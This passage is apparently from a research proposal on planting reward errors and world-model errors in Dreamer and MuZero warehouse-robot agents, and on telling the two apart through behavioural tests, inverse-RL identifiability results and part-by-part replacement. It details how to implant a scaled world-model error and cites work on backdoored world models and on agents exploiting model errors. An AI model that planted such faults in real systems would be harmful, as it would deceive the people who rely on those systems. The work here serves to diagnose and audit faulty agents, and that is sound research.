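*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for correcting a world model trained in a simulator. The method freezes the whole model, including its encoder and reward head, and trains a small extra network on transitions from the real environment, without reward labels. The extra network adds a correction *e* to the original model's scores *u* for the possible next latent states, and a softmax turns the sum into probabilities. The actor and critic then train inside the corrected model. About 17 minutes of driving, or 10,000 steps, was enough to adapt a small lane-following robot.

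An experimenter could use the method in reverse by training the extra network on relabelled trips. Multiplying the correction by a number κ would then set the strength of the planted error:

$$\hat\sigma=\mathrm{softmax}(u+\kappa e).$$

At κ = 0 the agent has its original world model. In a simplified case with only two outcomes, broken and intact, suppose the full correction lowers the probability of breakage from 0.5 to 0.05. Then κ = 0.59 gives a probability of about 0.15, and κ = 0.75 gives about 0.10.

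Lanier and colleagues' model has no recurrent memory and assumes that each observation shows the whole state. A standard Dreamer agent has a recurrent network, and changing it would also change how the agent encodes real observations, so the experimenter should freeze it and correct only the dynamics predictor. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) is a partial precedent. It uses a third-generation Dreamer agent that updates only its transition dynamics after deployment and keeps its reward head. In MuZero, the experimenter would freeze the reward output and train the rest of the dynamics function to produce the latent state that the representation function gives for a real, intact parcel.

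### How the error reaches the value head and the policy

In Dreamer, a planted model error has no effect on a finished agent until the actor retrains inside the altered model. The critic normally retrains alongside the actor and inherits a value error from the model. Withholding and relabelling also produce this value error, because the critic and actor learn from the faulty model throughout training. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that the effects of tampered data can grow when a world model generates training data for other parts of a system.

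To keep the values sound, the experimenter could freeze the original critic and retrain only the actor. The original robot takes the long route, so its critic gives the start of the trip a value of 8. If the altered model puts the probability of breakage at 0.1, imagined short trips earn 9 on average, and the actor learns to prefer them. The imagined trajectory must extend past the wet patch, where the critic correctly gives an intact parcel a value of 10. Dreamer's return also mixes in the critic's estimates at intermediate steps, so the incentive to take the short route may be weaker than these numbers suggest.

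MuZero's search uses the altered dynamics immediately, and a frozen value head can remain correct. The old policy prior still favours the long route, so the experimenter has to retrain it on the new searches, as with agent A. If the value head also keeps learning, its targets come mostly from real rewards, which limits how far the error spreads.

### How agents find the errors in their models

World-model training reduces the average prediction error over the recordings, but an agent's performance depends on the few predictions that determine its choices. If wet crossings make up 1% of the steps, a model that mispredicts every wet crossing and nothing else is 99% accurate, but still leads the robot to break parcels. However, a model that always gets the colour of the walls wrong may never cause a bad choice. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* likewise notes that a tampered model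 can look accurate on average but fail in exactly the states that matter for safety.

Choosing the option the model rates highest also favours options it overrates, which is how model exploitation arises in practice. Suppose ten routes are each worth 8, and the model independently rates each one 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the robot almost always picks an overrated route even though the errors average to zero.

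In an early case, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some imagined games, and it could even extinguish fireballs as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that fireballs can't be extinguished this way in the real game. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions almost deterministic, the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the agent did, so the agent didn't have to search for this model error.

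Recent examples come from robots that learn inside video models. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *WoVR* that a world model can predict a successful grasp where the real robot fails. They trained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and started some attempts inside the world model close to critical moments so that fewer errors could build up beforehand. They also retrained the world model on attempts by the improved policy. On simulated tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that treated its world model as an ordinary simulator. On the longest tasks, the earlier method brought no improvement. Jiang and colleagues also changed the video model itself, so reduced exploitation of the model's errors may not explain the whole difference. The problem persists, and *WoVR+* (2026) adds that overly random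 exploration can worsen the model's errors.

Agent B may exploit errors that nobody planted. The experimenter should therefore record where each parcel breaks and reject an agent that breaks many of them away from wet floors.

### Rewards for states that never occur

A wrong model can also predict an impossible state, for which the correct reward is unclear. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in a small game called Shooter. The player loses 1 point for firing a bullet, gains 20 for hitting the middle of a target, and gains 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The paper's model predicts each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels. If the patch is too small to show the approaching bullet, the model produces a malformed explosion that the game never displays.

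The game can't show that image, so no recording can determine its reward. A reward function could give it any number and still be right about every screen the game can show. Talvitie suggests 20, because the bullet has hit the middle of the target, but this answer depends on the flaw in this model.

His analysis runs the same actions in the environment and the model side by side. Let *s*ₜ be the real state at step *t* and *z*ₜ the model's state. If *Q* is the true value of an action over *T* steps and *Q̂* the model's value for it, the average error satisfies

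$$\mathbb{E}\,|Q_T-\hat Q_T|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|.$$

Each side adds up rewards over the same steps, so the two totals can't differ by more than the sum of the differences at each step. The result requires a deterministic environment and imagined actions that do not depend on the current state. The bound doesn't measure whether *z*ₜ resembles *s*ₜ. A model that predicts nonsensical states can still support good plans if the reward head gives each one the reward that the real state would have earned.

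Talvitie tested this with 50 trials per method. When the patch was too small, planning failed with a hand-written reward function that was correct for every real screen. Planning was about as good as with a perfect model when the reward function was trained on the model's own states and the model was also trained on its own predictions. In another version, the middle of each target moved from side to side. The model could predict all the other pixels, but after ordinary training its errors multiplied over the imagined steps until planning failed.

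Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, handle unreliable states differently, by training a separate network to estimate an imagined video's unreliability, *H*, from 0 to 1, and multiplying the reward by 1 − α*H*. With α at 0.3 and *H* at 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 8.5. A real robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts after this training, compared with 27 of 40 before, but that is too few attempts to be sure of an improvement.

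Suppose agent B's model predicts a parcel fused with the shelf, and its reward head gives this state a reward of 10. The high reward should count as part of a model error if the reward head correctly scores every state that can occur. An objective error would remain if the predictions were correct, but this error would disappear because the agent would never score a fused parcel. The experimenter can test the reward head on similar real states, such as a parcel leaning against the shelf. If it scores those wrongly, the agent has both a model error and an objective error.

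Fixing an agent by changing its reward head does not prove that its objective was wrong. Talvitie made his agent plan well by changing its reward model, but the original reward function was correct for every real screen. The new one compensated for a faulty world model.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example of a repair that can make things worse. In their maze, one imagined route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the three-step route and so reinforce the error. The same person may choose the seven-step route if asked which is more realistic. The researchers retrain the dynamics on answers about realism, and in 10 × 10 mazes 1,600 simulated answers raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%.

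### Plans that depend on unreachable states

Some wrong predictions show ordinary states that the agent can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which the player needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster and can't drop either. After the player picks up the sword, a screen showing the player without it is a real state that can no longer be reached, while a screen with no player on it is impossible at any point. In one of the paper's planning agents, about 5% of the imagined targets were real states that were out of reach and about 3% were impossible.

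Zhao and colleagues name MuZero and Dreamer among the methods that treat every state the model generates as reachable. They added a network that estimates how many steps away a target state is, so that the agent could reject targets it would probably never reach. Two planners then relied less often on infeasible targets and did better on new layouts. In a Dyna agent, rejecting such states also brought the learned values closer to the correct ones, which supports an earlier hypothesis by Aminmansour and colleagues about hallucinated values. The tests used small grid worlds because researchers can calculate which states are reachable in them.

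Zhao and colleagues use "delusional behavior" for goal misgeneralization as well as for behavior caused by model errors. If a robot heads for an unreachable state because its model wrongly predicts that it will get there, the fault is a model error, even if the robot moves competently.

For a matched pair, the best wrong prediction is an ordinary state that the action doesn't lead to. In the deterministic warehouse, this would be an intact parcel on the far side of the wet patch after a fast crossing. The correct reward for delivering an intact parcel is 10, so the reward head makes no error when it outputs 10.

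### Making the two agents match

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published matched pair. The closest work it found was *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which altered the world models of TD-MPC2 and two Dreamer-type agents but left the decision-making part unchanged. The agents took actions chosen by the researchers when a certain object was in view, and otherwise kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. *TrojanWorld* counts the encoder and reward head as parts of the world model, so its agents may have perception or objective errors as well as model errors.

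The matching procedure proposed here starts with a target harm rate, the share of test trips on which the harm counter records a broken parcel. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any reversal caused by a model error, some wrong reward can reproduce it, but that a model error cannot always reproduce a reversal caused by a wrong reward. It therefore makes sense to build agent B first. The experimenter adjusts κ until agent B reaches the target harm rate, then adjusts agent A's penalty until agent A does too.

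In a single layout, the choice of route flips suddenly, so the harm rate may jump from 0% to 50%. Across varied layouts, the rate rises gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that the short route is always worth 5, because it earns 10 but breaks half the parcels, and that the long route's value varies evenly between 5 and 10 across layouts. An agent that wrongly values the short route at 9 takes it in the 80% of layouts where the long route is worth less than 9, so it breaks parcels on 40% of all trips.

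| | Penalty for breakage | Predicted probability of breakage | Learned value of short route | Short trips | Harm rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Agent A | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 80% | 40% | 5.9 |
| Agent B | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 80% | 40% | 5.9 |

If the target harm rate is 40%, the experimenter might start agent B at κ = 0.59. Agent B then predicts a 0.15 probability of breakage, values the short route at 8.5, and has a harm rate of 35%. Raising κ to 0.75 and retraining the actor brings the harm rate to about 40%. For agent A, the experimenter changes the penalty on every recorded breakage from 10 to 2.

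Agents with the same harm rate can still behave differently. An agent that took the short route on a random 80% of trips would break 40% of its parcels, as agents A and B do, but its average return would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 5.5. Agents A and B earn 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 5.9 because they take the long route where it is worth most. The experimenter should compare average returns and the routes chosen in each layout. If the returns differ, the experimenter may be able to match them by adjusting how random the agents' choices are, and should then check the harm rate again.

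With 1,000 test trips, a measured harm rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 9,200 trips. Both agents should face the same layouts and the same random breakages, so that chance affects them equally. The final comparison should use layouts that were not used for tuning, because repeated adjustments can produce a match on the tuning layouts by luck.

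Both agents in a pair should also start from the same unaltered agent. With ten random seeds, the experimenter trains ten unaltered agents and makes an agent A and an agent B from each. If agent A came from one seed and agent B from another, differences in their behavior could come partly from the seeds and not only from the planted faults.

Both agents need the same amount of training at every stage, including the stages that plant the other agent's fault. Agent A should receive a correction network trained on true outcomes, and agent B should receive a new reward head trained on true rewards. Otherwise, an investigator could identify agent B because only it would have a correction network. Both agents need new critics and actors, trained for the same number of steps. Agent B will then have an inherited value error, so a version with its original critic is better suited to a separate, easier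 test. If the harm rates still differ, the experimenter should change the strength of a planted error and repeat the training, instead of training one agent for longer.

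## What behaviour alone can reveal

An investigator may have to diagnose an agent from its choices alone, without access to its reward head, value head or world model. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function behind such choices, and structural econometrics does the same for people's economic decisions. Both fields treat an agent as acting on a reward and on its beliefs about transition probabilities. In these terms, agent A has a wrong reward and agent B has wrong beliefs.

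An agent's choices in a single environment determine neither its reward function nor its transition model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this partly by counting unknowns. In a warehouse with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 30 independent probabilities, three for each state. The reward function has 40 values and the transition model has 360 independent probabilities, so 30 numbers would have to determine 400.

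### One policy, many explanations

The mathematics is simplest for an agent with a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's value and λ sets how random the choice is. This policy is optimal for an agent that earns a bonus for varying its choices, and Dreamer's actor trains with such a bonus. With λ = 1, agents A and B both take the short route 88% of the time, because both value it at 10 and the long route at 8.

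Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given softmax policy π. An investigator can pick any function *v* of the state, and exactly one reward makes π optimal with *v* as its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The simplest choice is to set *v* to 0 everywhere. The reward is then λ times the logarithm of the action probabilities, or −0.13 for the short route and −2.13 for the long one. The difference is 2, the same as between 10 and 8, so the fit is perfect. But this reward describes a robot that gains from turning onto the short route and not from anything that happens afterwards. The formula also no longer contains the transition probabilities, so the reward fits whether the robot predicts breakages correctly, wrongly or not at all.

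An agent that always takes its best action reveals even less about its reward. Cao and colleagues point out that every action is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward is consistent with anything such an agent does.

Inferring beliefs from behaviour raises a similar problem. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for inferring beliefs when the reward is known. They note that behaviour on one task may fit a belief that every action leads straight to the best next state. A robot with this belief would expect the parcel to reach the shelf whatever it did, so no action could count as a mistake. This explanation is a little weaker than the logarithmic reward, because a softmax agent that thought all actions equally good would take each route half the time. To explain a clear preference, the robot must expect more from the favoured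 route than from the other. Some preferences can't be explained this way, since a wrong model can't reproduce every effect of a wrong reward.

Investigators can avoid these empty explanations by assuming in advance what the agent believes or what it values, but that assumption may then decide the diagnosis. Economists, for example, often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Suppose an investigator knows that the long route is worth 8 and infers from the robot's choices that it values the short route at 10. If the investigator assumes the robot's beliefs are correct, then 10 − 0.5*c* = 10, so the penalty *c* is 0 and the robot has an objective error. If the investigator instead assumes the correct penalty of 10, then 10 − 10*p* = 10, so the robot's probability of breakage *p* is 0 and it has a model error. The first assumption would lead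 an investigator to diagnose an objective error in both Agent A and Agent B, and the second would lead to a diagnosis of model error in both.

Sometimes it is safe to assume what the reward is. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. Someone who suspects that a robot has the wrong reward can't assume the reward is known.

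### Correct beliefs and a second environment

Even if an agent's beliefs are correct, its behaviour in one environment isn't enough to identify its reward. Suppose agent C predicts breakages correctly, and its learned reward includes the full penalty of 10 but also adds 5 points for crossing the wet patch. It values the short route at 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, so it behaves exactly like agent A, even though the two have different objective errors.

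Agent C's reward is agent A's reward after reward shaping, which adds γ times the expected value of *h* in the next state and subtracts the value of *h* in the current one. *h* can be any function of the state, and here it is 10 for a broken parcel and 0 otherwise. Rawat and Rust explain that shaping never changes the policy in the environment it was computed for, but can change it once the dynamics change. If every crossing broke the parcel, agent A would still value the short route at 10, while agent C would value it at 15 − 10 = 5 and take the long route.

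Cao and colleagues turned this into the theorem behind the claim that a second environment can reveal the reward. It covers two softmax agents with the same reward, or one agent in two settings. The environments have the same finite sets of states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The investigator knows these, along with λ and both policies, and each agent's policy is optimal for the true dynamics of its environment. The environments must also be "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions *w* and *w̃* satisfy

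$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Under these conditions, either no reward fits both policies or only one does, up to an added constant.

The proof compares two versions of the earlier formula. Each policy leaves one function unknown, *v* in the first environment and *ṽ* in the second, but both versions must give the same reward. This gives one linear equation for each state and action, or 40 equations in 20 unknowns for the ten-state warehouse. The value-distinguishing condition ensures that these equations determine everything except a constant. Here too, less can be learned from an agent that always takes its best action. Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work on such agents. That work used several specially chosen environments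 and recovered only rewards that depend on the state alone, up to a constant and a scaling factor.

The condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent one that a computer can test. The test places the matrices *I* − γ*T*ₐ and *I* − γ̃*T̃*ₐ side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of states.

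Rolland and colleagues also proved that the condition always fails if some variable changes without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state. For example, a warehouse robot could earn an extra point whenever it rains, and its choices would never reveal this, because nothing it does affects the rain. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a diagnosis, since a reward that affects no choice causes no harm. Small errors in the transition matrices are a more serious problem, because they can change the matrices' rank. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that errors in estimated policies and transitions can make the answer unstable when the equations are nearly redundant.

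Two warehouses that differ only in how often parcels break on the short route do not meet the condition. If their discount factors are equal, *w* and *w̃* can be the same function and take any values, as long as a broken parcel and an intact one get the same value. Much of the reward therefore stays ambiguous. But the equations for this case show that the two policies determine how much less the agent values a broken parcel than an intact one, and this difference exposes agent A.

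For a softmax agent with λ = 1, the log-odds of taking the short route equal the difference in value between the routes. When the probability of breakage rises from 0.5 to 1, agent A's log-odds stay at 2, and it still takes the short route 88% of the time. Agent C's log-odds fall from 2 to −3, and its share of short trips falls to 5%. Since its log-odds fall by 5 when the probability rises by 0.5, the implied penalty for breakage is 10, which is correct.

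If agent B predicts no breakages in either warehouse, its log-odds also stay at 2, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it has no penalty for breakage. The theorem doesn't apply to agent B because it requires the agent to act on the true dynamics.

### Known rewards and several tasks

An investigator can recover beliefs in a similar way if the rewards are known and the tasks vary. Suppose the investigator knows the robot's rewards but not the probabilities it assigns, on the short route, to breaking the parcel (*p*) and to getting stuck and earning nothing (*d*). The robot then values the route at 10(1 − *d*) − 10*p*. If it takes the two routes equally often, this value is 8, so *d* and *p* add up to 0.2. A second task, with padded parcels whose breakage carries no penalty, can distinguish *d* from *p*. The short route is now worth 10 to the robot if it expected only breakages,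 and 8 if it expected only to get stuck.

Reddy and colleagues built a general method on this idea. Their agents or human users perform several tasks *i* with known rewards *R*ᵢ, and the method looks for one transition model *T* that makes all the observed actions likely. Each task has its own action values *Q*ᵢ, which determine the softmax policy πᵢ, but all tasks share *T*. The method minimises

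$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}-\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where the first term covers the observed actions. The second penalises any mismatch δᵢ between *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) and the reward plus discounted value that *T* predicts. The weight ρ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the method could fit the actions with values that no transition model would produce.

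Reddy and colleagues simulated users with severely wrong beliefs about how their actions moved them around a grid or a continuous two-dimensional space. The researchers had chosen these beliefs, so they could check that the method recovered them accurately, and it did. In the grid world, accuracy improved with more tasks. If the users' beliefs were close to the true dynamics, accuracy also improved when the researchers restricted the inferred model to next states that some action could really reach.

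They then used the recovered beliefs to infer unknown rewards on new tasks. An ordinary method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the users' beliefs were correct, but learned accurate ones when given the recovered beliefs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to telling agents A and B apart, because a wrong belief is no longer mistaken for a wrong reward. But the artificial users chose their actions by the softmax rule that the method assumes, and a trained MuZero or Dreamer agent follows that rule only roughly.

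In a separate test, 12 people played Lunar Lander with nine landing sites, each treated as a task. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program that used this estimate to correct their actions helped them land more often. Nobody knows what the players believed, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the estimate was right. The inferred models in the continuous tasks had no more than seven parameters, far fewer than a neural world model.

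Two theoretical results give conditions under which an agent's behaviour reveals its world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent's policy and known goals can reveal its subjective world model with bounded error, provided its behaviour is highly consistent with that model. The behaviour need not be optimal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a related theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in the mechanisms around them. If such an agent always stays within δ of the best achievable utility, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect utility. The error in that model disappears as δ goes to zero. The theorem is therefore least informative about the agents whose model errors do the most harm, such as Agent B, which loses 3 points on every ordinary wet floor.

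### When neither is known

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, tried to estimate everything at once. They distinguish the agent's reward *R*, its beliefs *P*_A and the true dynamics *P*, and look for the combination that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. For one recording, the part of the log-likelihood that matters is

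$$\sum_t\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;R,P_A)+\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The agent's beliefs appear only in the first term, where they are mixed with the reward. The second term contains the outcomes of its actions and does not depend on what the agent expected.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct, so the recorded outcomes were evidence about both those beliefs and the true dynamics. A simulated agent crossed a satellite map where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Estimating rewards and dynamics together needed fewer recordings than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately, and it predicted behaviour better on a second map. These results are good evidence that rewards and true dynamics can be learned together. They don't show that the method can find a wrong belief, because the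 simulated agent had none. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of the method on users with wrong beliefs. It recovered rewards better than chance but much less accurately than their own method, which had first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They also found that inferring beliefs without known rewards was usually too difficult in practice.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, had more success with a simulated animal that looked for food in two boxes. The animal was wrong about how often food appeared and disappeared. For example, it put the chance of food appearing in the first box at 0.2 per time step instead of the true 0.15. It also had costs for its actions, such as 0.3 for opening a box. Wu and colleagues recovered both the wrong beliefs and the costs from the animal's actions and observations. They knew the structure of the task and had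 to estimate only a handful of numbers. The animal also faced varied situations, unlike the robot choosing between two routes, and this probably helped too. Its choices depended on changing colour cues and on when it had last opened each box.

All these methods assume a behavioural model, a rule that connects an agent's reward to its policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the rule is wrong. They considered agents that always act optimally and two kinds that only choose better actions more often. For each, they worked out which rewards can't be distinguished by observing the policy, and exactly how far a real policy may depart from the rule before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also let rewards depend on the state that an action leads to, which exposes ambiguities that the analysis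 by Cao and colleagues does not capture. This matters for agents A and C, whose rewards differ in whether breakage itself counts.

Skalse and Abate also review earlier work on the problem. In one experimental study, wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved. In a theoretical study, Armstrong and Mindermann found that when a learner infers the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data, some degenerate solutions always remain, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.

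In calculations for the robot, an investigator who assumes its beliefs are correct infers a penalty equal to the real penalty multiplied by the ratio of the believed probability of breakage to the true one. An unaltered robot that puts this probability at 0.4 instead of 0.5 appears to have a penalty of 8, which is close enough to the real value of 10. When breakage is rare, a small error in the believed probability matters much more. A robot with the same real penalty that predicts 0.05 when the truth is 0.01 appears to have a penalty of 50.

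MuZero's temperature can also distort the values inferred from behaviour. If search visits favour the short route by 4 to 1, the odds of taking it are 4 to 1 at *T* = 1 but 256 to 1 at *T* = 0.25. An investigator who treats both as softmax choices with λ = 1 would infer a difference in value of 1.4 at *T* = 1 and 5.5 at *T* = 0.25, although the search was the same. The visit counts also reflect the policy prior. Calibrating the behavioural model on unaltered agents, in tasks where the experimenter knows the right values, would be a sensible precaution.

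### Changing the dynamics while the task stays the same

The identification results suggest the behavioural tests below for a matched pair. Nobody appears to have tried them on such a pair.

In the first test, the experimenter adds several new floor surfaces to the short route, each with its own colour and probability of breaking a parcel. The rewards do not change. All agents need to have encountered these surfaces in training so that they can recognise which probability applies. The table shows which route each agent takes and the value it assigns to the short route. The long route is still worth 8.

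| | Never breaks | Breaks half the time | Always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10, short | 5, long | 0, long |
| Agent A | 10, short | 10, short | 10, short |
| Agent B, correct on the new surfaces | 10, short | 5, long | 0, long |
| Agent B, wrong on the new surfaces too | 10, short | 10, short | 10, short |
| Agent C | 15, short | 10, short | 5, long |

If agent B's world model is correct on the new surfaces, the robot behaves like an unaltered agent there, which suggests that its harmful trips across the original wet patch come from a wrong prediction. If the error extends to the new surfaces, agent B becomes indistinguishable from agent A by behaviour. This may well happen, because a network that has learned from altered recordings that parcels survive wet floors could also predict that they survive other slippery floors.

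The investigator could also make the reverse mistake. If the experimenter removed the penalty only for breakages on the original wet patch, agent A's reward head may still penalise breakages elsewhere. Agent A would then avoid the dangerous surfaces, and the investigator would wrongly blame its world model.

Testing intermediate probabilities of breakage exposes agent C. An unaltered agent switches to the long route once the probability exceeds 0.2, but agent C switches only once it exceeds 0.7. An investigator who tried only the surface that always breaks parcels would see agent C take the long route and might mistake it for agent B.

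In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on how an agent guided by a world model may behave in environments where nobody has observed it. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what behavioural data alone can predict.

### Making the harm certain and familiar

The second test uses the case where agents A and B should differ most. The experimenter dries the floor and hangs a low beam across the short route, so that every parcel passing under it breaks. Agent A, which has no penalty for breakage, still values the short route at 10 and takes it. Agent B has the full penalty. If it predicts the breakage correctly, it values the short route at 10 − 10 = 0 and takes the long route, which it values at 8.

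For this test, the harm has to come from a cause that agent B's world model has learned correctly. A certain harm isn't enough, because in the deterministic warehouse for MuZero, every fast crossing of the wet patch breaks the parcel, and agent B still predicts that none will. A robot that avoids breakages will rarely choose to go under the beam, so the experimenter should add recorded trips under it to every agent's training data and leave their outcomes unaltered. A Dreamer agent also needs imagined trips that start near the beam for its actor to learn from.

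For example, both agents in the matched pair from the previous section take the short route in 80% of layouts when the floor is wet. With the beam in place, agent A, whose penalty is 2, values the short route at 10 − 2 = 8 and takes it in the 60% of layouts where the long route is worth less than that. Agent B never takes it. Ten layouts would be enough to see the difference, because the chance that agent A takes the long route in all ten is about 0.01%.

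But suppose agent B's model error extends to the beam, so that it predicts a 0.1 probability of breakage there, the same as on wet floors. It then values the short route at 9 and takes it in 80% of layouts, more often than agent A does. Someone who knew the size of both planted faults could recognise this from about 100 layouts, where the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. An investigator who didn't know would probably conclude that the robot doesn't mind breaking parcels.

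Other faults can produce either result. A robot whose actor or policy prior favours the short route will also go under the beam, so it will look like agent A. Taking the long route rules out a missing penalty, but the robot's trips across the wet patch could still come from a perception error.

### Changing the task while the dynamics stay the same

In the third test, the floor is wet again and the robot carries scrap. Scrap earns 20 points if it breaks on the short route and nothing if it stays intact. A crusher at the end of the long route always breaks it, but this earns only 8 points. Agent A predicts that the wet patch will break the scrap half the time, so it values the short route at 0.5 × 20 = 10 and takes it. Agent B predicts no breakage, so it values the short route at 0 and goes to the crusher. The agents again choose differently, this time because of what they predict rather than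 what they penalise.

The agent must be trained on the new task, so the experimenter could train every agent on both ordinary parcels and scrap from the start, with a label showing which it is carrying. Adding the task later would mean retraining the reward head and, in Dreamer, the critic and actor, so the test would no longer rely on behaviour alone.

This test fails under different conditions from the first two. If agent A's objective error extends to scrap, its reward head may not respond to breakage at all. Agent A would then predict no extra reward from breaking scrap on the wet patch and might behave like agent B. The experimenter can check for this by blocking the short route and seeing whether the robot takes scrap to the crusher. Even if it does, it may have learned to value reaching the crusher rather than breaking the scrap, so it should also have other familiar ways to break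 scrap, such as dropping it from a shelf.

The scrap test also works only if agent B's model makes the same error about scrap as about parcels. If the training data includes real trips with scrap over wet floors, agent B may learn that scrap breaks there while still predicting that parcels don't. It would then take the short route and look like agent A. The experimenter should therefore withhold or relabel the scrap trips in the same way as the parcel trips.

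So a model error that spreads widely can spoil the tests with new floors and the beam, but it helps the scrap test. An investigator can therefore use scrap to check the beam result. With the beam in place, a robot that expects it to break things should carry scrap under it for 20 points instead of going to the crusher for 8. If the robot does so but takes ordinary parcels the long way round, it predicts the breakage and avoids it for parcels, as agent B should. If it takes both under the beam, an objective error is the more likely explanation, though a habit of taking the short route would look the same. A robot that takes scrap to the crusher but carries parcels under the beam probably doesn't expect the beam to break anything, so its choice with parcels is little evidence about its reward.

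## Replacing one part of the agent at a time

The behavioural tests depend on how far an agent's errors extend to new floors and new cargo, which an investigator can't see from outside. With access to the agent's parts, the investigator can instead apply the definitions of the two faults directly, by replacing the agent's predictions or scores with correct ones. The full test has four runs, in which the agent uses its own parts, correct dynamics only, a correct objective only, or both. No published study appears to have run this test on agents with planted faults, so it remains a proposal, but several experiments have replaced or retrained single parts of similar agents.

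Two new agents make the warehouse example harder. Agent C puts the probability of breakage at 0.3 and the penalty for it at 6. This agent C is different from the one in the behavioural tests, which earned a bonus for crossing the wet patch. Agent D puts both numbers at 0. The true values are still 0.5 and 10, and the long route is worth 8. The table shows each agent's value for the short route and the route it takes.

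| | Own parts | Correct dynamics only | Correct objective only | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10, short | 10, short | 5, long | 5, long |
| Agent B | 10, short | 5, long | 10, short | 5, long |
| Agent C | 8.2, short | 7, long | 7, long | 5, long |
| Agent D | 10, short | 10, short | 10, short | 5, long |

Agents A and B each respond to only one replacement, as before. Either replacement fixes agent C, while agent D needs both. The run with both parts correct is also a control. An agent that still takes the short route in that run has some other fault, such as too little search, a perception error or a habit in its actor or policy prior.

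### When both parts are wrong

Agent C breaks parcels only because it has both errors. With either one alone, it would value the short route at 7 and take the long route. In agent D, either error alone would cause the harm. Both agents have two faulty parts, but the order of the tests can make it look as if only one is faulty. An investigator who corrects agent C's dynamics first will see the harm stop and blame the world model, while one who starts with the objective will blame the objective. With agent D, the investigator will blame whichever part they correct last.

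Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, remove the effect of order by averaging over all possible orders. Let *H* be 1 if the agent takes the short route in a run and 0 if it takes the long one. The share of the blame that goes to the dynamics is

$$\phi_{\text{dyn}}=\tfrac12\big[(H_{\text{own}}-H_{\text{dyn}})+(H_{\text{obj}}-H_{\text{both}})\big],$$

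and swapping "dyn" and "obj" gives the share for the objective. Agent A's dynamics get 0 and its objective gets 1, and agent B's shares are the reverse. Agents C and D both get one half for each part, although one replacement repairs agent C and agent D needs two. A separate interaction term tells them apart:

$$I=H_{\text{own}}-H_{\text{dyn}}-H_{\text{obj}}+H_{\text{both}}.$$

It is 1 for agent C, −1 for agent D, and 0 for agents A and B.

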